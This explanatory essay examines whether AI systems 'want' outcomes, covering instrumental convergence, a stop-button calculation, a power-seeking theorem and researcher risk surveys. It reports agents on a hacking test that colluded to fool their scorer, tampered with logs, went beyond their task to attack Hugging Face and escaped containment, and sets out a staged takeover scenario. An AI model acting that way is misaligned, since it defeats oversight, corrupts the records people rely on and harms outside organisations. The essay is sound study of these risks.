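A hungry person wants food in the sense of feeling a desire for it. In a weaker sense, a system "wants" a result if it steers towards it and finds another route when one is blocked. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, wants to win only in this weaker sense. If its opponent defends against one attack, it looks for another, but nobody thinks it feels disappointed when it loses. A player who expects Stockfish to do whatever helps it win will predict its moves far better than one who expects random moves. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and a chess computer was one of his examples.

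Soares and Yudkowsky's argument needs only the thinner sense of wanting, which is steering toward an outcome. They write that whether Stockfish really wants to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* quotes the remark and objects that the answer affects what we should expect an AI to do. The objection is right for some predictions. A being that dreaded being switched off might resist even after finishing its task, and one that hated people might hurt them for no further purpose. Steering alone gives no reason to expect either behavior, but knowing that Stockfish feels nothing doesn't help anyone beat it at chess.

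Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Such reasoning is justified only as far as it predicts what a system does. It works for Stockfish, which plays to win in every game. It works less well for a language model, because the same model can argue for a proposal in one conversation and against it in the next. A chatbot may therefore pursue very few goals consistently, but an agent that has a task, tools and several days to work may pursue a goal much more persistently.

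Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* presents a technical version of the objection from an AI practitioner who writes under the name Sam. Before transformers, developers could teach a machine to "want" things in a fairly straightforward way. A game-playing program recorded which moves brought it closer to its goal over tens of millions of trials, and used these records to choose later moves. The method worked very well for chess, Go and simple video games, but a more complicated world needs many more trials. Sam thinks fears of a machine single-mindedly pursuing a goal come partly from that period.

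Pre-training on text does avoid this method, but developers now also reward language models for completing tasks. These models have already learned a great deal about the world from text, so they don't have to discover by trial and error what a password is. The practitioner's history therefore explains why a purely pre-trained model may have no goals, but it is less reassuring about agents.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers "nothing much". In a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, he and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Natural selection in the wild favours animals that look after themselves, whereas breeders can choose docile ones. The comparison improves on Andreessen's point that AI has no evolutionary history, because it also explains why competition between AI products need not make them selfish. Its weakness is that developers, like breeders, can select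 only for what they observe. If they reward agents for persistence, they may get agents that keep going when they should stop.

### Why different goals call for the same means

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name of instrumental convergence, a term that many AI researchers still don't know. The reasoning goes like this:

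1. A system chooses its actions by how much they help to bring about some result.
2. A few conditions help with almost any result, such as continuing to run and having money, information and computing power.
3. Systems with very different goals therefore have a reason to secure the same conditions.
4. People also need these conditions or can take them away, so the system has a reason to get around people.

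The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, writes that a system needs no consciousness or desire for domination to act against people, only "competence aimed at a goal". He had noticed ChatGPT ending its answers with teasers that invited another question. When he asked why it wanted to continue, it replied that "want" was a figure of speech but mentioned "optimization pressure". A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence, but if longer conversations scored well in training, the habit could develop without the system wanting to continue.

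The standard example is shutdown, where an agent's best plan depends on how likely its operators are to catch it disabling the stop button. Suppose the agent is scored only on finishing a task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody stops it, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If disabling the button carries a 30% risk that the operators notice and stop it for good, its chance falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, so it does better to leave the button alone. If the agent were more skilful and the risk of detection were only 10%, disabling the button would raise its chance to 81%.

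The agent's goal is the same in both cases, and only its ability has changed. This is why people who fear AI are not reassured when present systems accept correction. By the same calculation, the agent would leave the button alone if its score counted interference as a failure, provided that training taught it to act on that score and the check caught every form of interference.

The strongest version of the argument concerns a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever it expects will produce the most of some quantity. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that such a system has reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially every resource in the universe. In its example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy or materials are scarce, each may still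 want what the other is using. An agent with a limited task, such as booking a flight, has much less reason to compete with anyone, and ordinary products are closer to this than to a maximiser.

Harm can also be a side effect. In a *Spectator* conversation with Phillips, Yudkowsky says that very powerful systems might not want to kill people but might do other things that kill them. A system that covered the planet with power stations and factories could make it uninhabitable even if it had no view about the inhabitants. This explains how extinction could happen without malice, but it assumes the system already has the power to cause it.

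In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the subject, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call the general argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. As they state it, advanced systems are likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions". Most of the dispute is about whether real systems will satisfy those assumptions.

### Chess engines, drones and a theorem

Sceptics point out in an exchange published by Human Progress that no chess engine has ever resisted being switched off, although the best ones play far better than any human. Stockfish doesn't resist because it represents only the chess game and can output only moves, so it has no information about its power switch and no way to affect it. To resist, a system needs more than skill in pursuing a goal. It also needs information about the switch and some means of interfering with it, and an agent with access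 to a company's computers may have both.

In the same exchange, the example is an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. One side asks where the drone's instinct for self-preservation is, and the other replies that the drone does preserve itself. Both are partly right. A competent drone would avoid being shot down on the way, because a wreck can't reach the target, and would then destroy itself on arrival. Instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation only as long as it serves the goal, so it differs from an animal's fear of death, and designers could in principle choose when it ends.

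The best-known mathematical result on the subject is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and four colleagues. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other rule would earn more reward. Turner and his colleagues proved that in many simplified worlds, for most possible ways of assigning rewards, an optimal policy keeps more options open and therefore tends to avoid being switched off.

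Suppose that shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the system choose among three others. If a designer assigns four different rewards to the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the system must stay on to get the highest reward. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99%. The proof doesn't rely on a survival instinct, because staying on is usually better just by making more outcomes available.

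Two things limit what this shows about real AI. First, developers don't choose goals at random. If they reliably reward a system for accepting shutdown, it doesn't matter that most conceivable goals would favour resistance. Second, training does not produce optimal policies. It strengthens whatever computations earned reward, and the resulting network may not pursue reward at all. An agent rewarded for tidying files may have learned habits of tidying, with no plan to protect its future reward.

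Turner himself has cautioned against applying the theorem to trained systems, but he does not dismiss the danger. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner also believes technical research on alignment is going better than expected. A person can therefore reject the theorem as evidence about today's networks and still think a catastrophe is far too likely.

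If a theorem about optimal policies cannot settle how trained agents behave, someone has to look at what they do.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the test's designers had not realised that certain flaws gave no access to the data.

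*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which studies the abilities and dangers of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. When they write that agents "believed" or "realized" something, they are describing what the agents wrote in their reasoning and what they did next, without implying that the agents felt anything.

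One agent concluded that its task was impossible and found a way to ask the others for help. About 1,200 agents joined in, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. They held the answers back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks immediately.

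The agents began large joint projects to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared equipment and credentials.

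Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they treated it as useful to the group. These agents had already joined a group devoted to cheating. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The others may never have come across the messages, in which case their absence from the attack is not evidence of restraint.

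These events match some of what instrumental convergence predicts. Agents with different tasks all sought information, computer access and allies, because all three were useful to them. The prediction of self-preservation fits less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others, and several ended their own runs early. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists this altruism towards other agents among the things she had not expected. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents assumed the loss was a technical fault and waited for it to pass, which agents intent on preserving themselves would be unlikely to do. However, a group whose members make sacrifices for one another may be harder to stop than a selfish one.

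The agents also tried to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it, apparently only in small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were always trying to trick the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But people use the same records to supervise agents, so a trick meant for the scorer could also mislead people.

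The investigators had about 1,300 detailed records, including the agents' reasoning. The records were too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The numbers are therefore estimates, but the overall account does not depend on any one of them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day.

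Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Because two companies were affected, a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. But both cases came from hacking tests, in which the models were told to break into something, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent that handles invoices would do the same.

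### Persistent agents and careless people

A reader who commented on Cotra's essay doubted whether "rogue agency" was the right description. The reader suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. On this interpretation, the agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised without wanting to harm Hugging Face. The reasons the agents wrote down fit this interpretation well, since nearly all of them concerned a test score.

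If that is what happened, Gowers's old argument fails as a general reassurance, because an agent can attack a company without wanting to hurt it. The implications for extinction are more limited, since getting a high score on a hacking test does not require killing anyone. Colin Fraser's remark that nothing shows lethal goals to be inevitable also still holds. The worry is about later agents that have larger tasks and more power, and that find people in their way.

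LeCun and Michael I. Jordan blame people. OpenAI wrote the instructions, included impossible tasks by mistake and let supposedly separate agents share a system through which they could communicate. It also had a warning on 4 July, when an earlier set of agents overloaded that system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, deleted the messages and fixed the weakness it had found. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were messaging one another. Another reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not used a computer disconnected from the internet and other machines.

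If bad engineering is the whole explanation, better engineering should prevent most such incidents, and extinction would require a long series of uncorrected blunders. This argument works well for what happened in July but less well as a forecast, because companies build agents to be useful, and an agent with no outside connections can't do much of the work customers pay for.

People also did not fully contain the agents. A large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by locking out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems after that date.

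The two interpretations are compatible. A leak in the sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they used it, and a company could work on both problems. Having many agents makes the sandbox harder to secure. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the rest. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

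Changing what agents do when they find a leak is also difficult. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano argued that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. "Want" here has its thinner sense of what the models steer towards, which developers can test by changing the check and seeing what the models do.

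### How far July was from a takeover

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that altered a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days to undermine the scoring of a whole test, working on projects that outlasted individual agents. Cotra was comparing how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were. Nobody has a scale for measuring those qualities, so her "50%" conveys how surprised she was.

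She describes the steps that might remain before agents could take over. They would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which she thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to do within six months of her August essay. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would come to control the development of later systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems, which could let the agents seize power by force.

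Cotra's six months apply only to the ability to set up the hidden operation. Every later stage would take time, and people might notice. She says the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. This alarms her, because she thinks they could easily have put more effort into both if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A sceptic can reply that no one has yet observed an ability to hide for months. The events of July showed that agents can cooperate and break into a company, but not that they can stay hidden from people looking for them.

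Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same sequence of events as a takeover attempt would. The main differences are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

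The two missing elements need different explanations. An agent could come to treat people as obstacles without any change in its goal if they stood between it and finishing the task, as in the stop button example. An ambition to take over would need a goal so large or open-ended that controlling everything helped. A test with a fixed number of points doesn't supply such a goal, though a standing instruction to make a company as profitable as possible might come closer.

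Even a successful takeover would not necessarily kill anyone, because AI depends on human workers and faces the physical obstacles that Eric Xing describes. The July incident is therefore better evidence about losing control of AI than about extinction.

The most relevant evidence would show what such agents do when success requires seriously harming people. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover that question, so their investigation could not establish whether the agents that knowingly attacked a company would have refused to do something much worse.

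## What surveys of AI researchers find

The attack on Hugging Face does not show how far AI agents would go in acting against people, so estimates of the danger still depend partly on judgement. Several organisations have asked AI researchers for their estimates. These surveys measure opinion, not danger, but unlike petitions they show how many of the people asked did not answer.

### The AI Impacts surveys

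The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of these surveys four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 to take part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

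Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period they specified.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
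| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In a separate question, all respondents had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for the worst category, and 38% of respondents gave that category at least 10%. However, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

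The means are much higher than the medians because a few high answers raise the mean without changing the median, which is the middle answer. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as the real figures for future AI advances with no time limit. If the highest answer were 20%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would still be 5%. A headline that researchers see a 16% risk would be right about the mean, although at least half the respondents answered 5% or less.

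AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The response rate was 10%, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. For the general question about future AI advances, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

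The doubled median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the middle answer can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

The respondents also gave these answers a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. But the sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean something much less severe than extinction, so the poll can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

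### How the wording changes the answers

The 2023 answers are inconsistent. Researchers asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction in any way gave a median of 5%, while those asked only about extinction through loss of control of advanced AI gave 10%. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. As a group, though, they seem to have found a specific scenario more convincing than the general category that contains it.

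Answers about timing are even less consistent. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

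They also cite a study of college graduates by Karger and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Some graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who got the question in its usual form, a difference that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

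Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She knows of only one study that found such a large effect. She adds that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent but felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of these questions itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. This could well raise the numbers, since a researcher who had never thought about extinction might assume that a serious question deserves an answer above zero.

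Another problem with the question about extremely bad outcomes is that it tells people to assume machines will one day surpass humans at every task. Someone who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if they do, sees a 5% chance of disaster by that route, but the survey would record 10%. The three questions specifically about extinction and disempowerment don't include that assumption. Grace also points out that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

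The answers vary too much with the wording of the questions for 5% or 10% to count as the field's considered estimate. But on each of the four questions in 2023, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and Dietterich's objection does not explain why so many did so when they could have entered zero.

### Who answers

Different groups give very different answers to nearly identical questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at an event at Harvard an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities, who were about to attend a summit on the subject, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

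Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

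If people with an interest in existential risk were more likely to accept AI Impacts' invitation, its figures would be too high, because such people are more likely to worry about the risk. AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking this effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they came to the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety researchers.

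The best evidence comes from respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to promote a subject they had barely considered.

This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, in which people refuse because they consider such surveys harmful or foolish. Grace knows of a few cases. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. One of the two objected that long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems.

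In the 2024 survey, about 760 researchers (51% of 1,489 respondents) gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. A cautious reader can treat that number as a minimum. Even if everyone who did not respond would have answered zero, 760 would still be about 4% of the 19,874 addresses AI Impacts wrote to. The survey is therefore enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher believes in the danger, but it is weaker evidence that half of them do.

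Neither figure covers practitioners who don't publish, such as an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably also reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used.

### The greatest worry

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression. The team invited 99,516 authors, randomly selected from a large online collection of AI papers, to take part in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% from people at universities or research organisations. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability, and received 3,718 answers. They sorted these into categories by hand, putting some answers in as many as three.

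No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, cited by 10.6% of respondents, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control were cited by 4.0%, and existential risk by 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's sense of the phrase, and worry mainly about how people deploy it.

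The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on the categories. A permanent loss of human power is existential on the usual definition, but disempowerment was a separate category, with 1.0%. Together, existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control would account for 8.4% of answers, almost as many as misinformation, if no answer fell into more than one of the three. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use when they found that nearly 25% of answers concerned the way people use AI. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

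Even 8.4% is far below the half of AI Impacts' respondents who gave 5% or more, but the two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity and a 90% chance that fake videos will distort the next election in her country. She would name fake videos as her biggest worry because they are nearly certain and will arrive soon. AI Impacts would count her among the half who see a substantial risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues would count her among the 97% who named something else.

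AI Impacts' respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asking researchers for their single greatest worry shows what occupies them, but it is a poor way to learn which risks they take seriously, because people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

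The two teams criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting. Grace says the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are right by their own definitions, since 7.6% of the people invited started the survey but only 4.3% were included in the analysis.

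### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

People may disagree about the danger of AI partly because they disagree about how capable it will become. The Forecasting Research Institute separated the two questions when it surveyed AI experts and other groups between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The experts answered once assuming slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

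Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepted these figures, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. Two people who agreed about how dangerous very capable AI would be could still give estimates that differ fivefold if only one of them expected it to arrive soon.

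These estimates include catastrophes from which the survivors might well recover, and exclude a permanent loss of human power in which nobody died, so they are not estimates of existential risk. The 10% for rapid progress therefore measures something different from the 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey.

The estimates depend heavily on how severe the event has to be. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before a much larger one.

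### Tools and agents

In March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts to learn the reasons for their views, which probability estimates alone don't show. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought of them. Gates also observed that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing. Arguments like Bostrom's may therefore have reached few of them, whatever their merits.

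For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, then rewrote the nine most important points as questionnaire statements for people to accept or reject. The questionnaire went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

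Respondents who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn AI off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Those who held the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to support taking catastrophic risks seriously. Overall, 37% agreed that AI systems would be tools without goals, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that such drives would emerge.

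However, the concerned and skeptical camps overlap. According to Field's summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures add up to 121%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, and Gary Marcus holds roughly this combination of views.

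The 2023 AI Impacts survey found similar doubts about whether AI will want anything. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Anyone who accepts instrumental convergence would expect a system that is good at finding unexpected ways to achieve goals to have at least some tendency to seek power.

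Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous, though the paper gives conflicting figures. In the summary, Field reports that only 21% had heard of the argument. A table in the same paper lists 63% as having either never heard of it or only heard of it, which would leave 37% who knew at least a little about it.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field suggests that this lack of familiarity influences how people assess the risk, so better explanations of the concepts might change some minds. But people's level of concern could instead influence how familiar they become with the concepts. People who worry about AI read about it and learn the vocabulary, while those who find the worry silly have no reason to. In that case, explaining the concepts to skeptics might not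 change their minds.

The way Field found respondents could also create the pattern by itself. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Suppose that among 100 other researchers, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and 40% of each group are worried. Adding ten safety researchers who all know the term and are all worried would raise the share of worried people among those who know it to 18 out of 30, or 60%, while the share among the rest would stay at 40%.

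An experiment could separate the explanations by choosing at random who learns the arguments, so that the choice doesn't depend on their interest. Field did give each respondent one of four short passages at random, but with 111 respondents, fewer than 30 read each passage, and a short passage teaches much less than the literature would.

AI Impacts' survey data are some evidence that unfamiliarity alone does not produce dismissal. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, not a much lower one, and those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Familiarity may still matter for some people. Timothy Gowers became more worried after he read the arguments, whereas LeCun and Michael I. Jordan have heard them for years and remain unconvinced.

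Concern about existential risk varies more clearly with researchers' expectations about the technology. In the University College London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry of 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Among Field's respondents, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

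This suggests that many researchers dismiss the danger because they don't expect AI to have the necessary abilities, at least not soon. LeCun gives the same kind of reason, and new results can strengthen or weaken it. All three surveys took place before the latest models came close to full marks on tests designed to be very hard for AI, so some respondents may since have changed their minds. But in the University College London survey, those who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so belief in AGI doesn't simply make people more cautious.

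### A question that nobody has asked

None of these surveys shows how many researchers accept the linear-algebra argument, because none of the organisers asked about it. The closest evidence is in the free-text answers to O'Donovan and colleagues, where one respondent gave their greatest worry about AI as "Nothing, it's just a software." About 52 people, or 1.4% of the answers, were in the category for no worries, and some of them may have had different reasons.

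Another respondent worried that people don't realize current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". This person denies that today's AI is intelligent but doesn't say whether it is dangerous or what its successors might do. Someone could write the same sentence out of fear that hospitals and courts will trust a statistical method with decisions it can't make.

Other answers are even less direct. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 people who got the question thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Some may have had the linear-algebra argument in mind. Others may have been thinking of people who fear that robots will come to hate them, and a researcher can think that fear is confused but still give a real probability to a different disaster. The 37% in Field's survey who expect tools without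 goals might have reached that view by thinking about how companies train and sell AI, as Boudry did, rather than about matrices.

The 2024 survey gives a rough upper limit on how many respondents dismiss the risk because AI is "just linear algebra". Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the 25th percentile answer was a 1% probability, so at most a quarter of respondents answered less than 1%. Anyone who was sure that arithmetic cannot endanger humanity should be in that group, unless they were allowing for people who use AI as a weapon. The group would also include researchers who put the risk near zero because they think language models are a dead end or see no route to extinction. The limit applies only to people who responded, and it may be quite different among practitioners who never publish.

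Knowing the mathematics doesn't seem to guarantee a low estimate of the risk. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

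A survey could measure support for the linear-algebra argument by asking researchers whether a neural network could endanger humanity, without anyone intending it to, if it could do everything the best human experts can. Researchers who relied on the argument would have to say no, while those who only doubted that such a network was possible could still say yes. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closest to this test. The median expert's estimate rose from 2% to 10% when the supposed AI was more capable, although some of that increase may reflect how people would use it.
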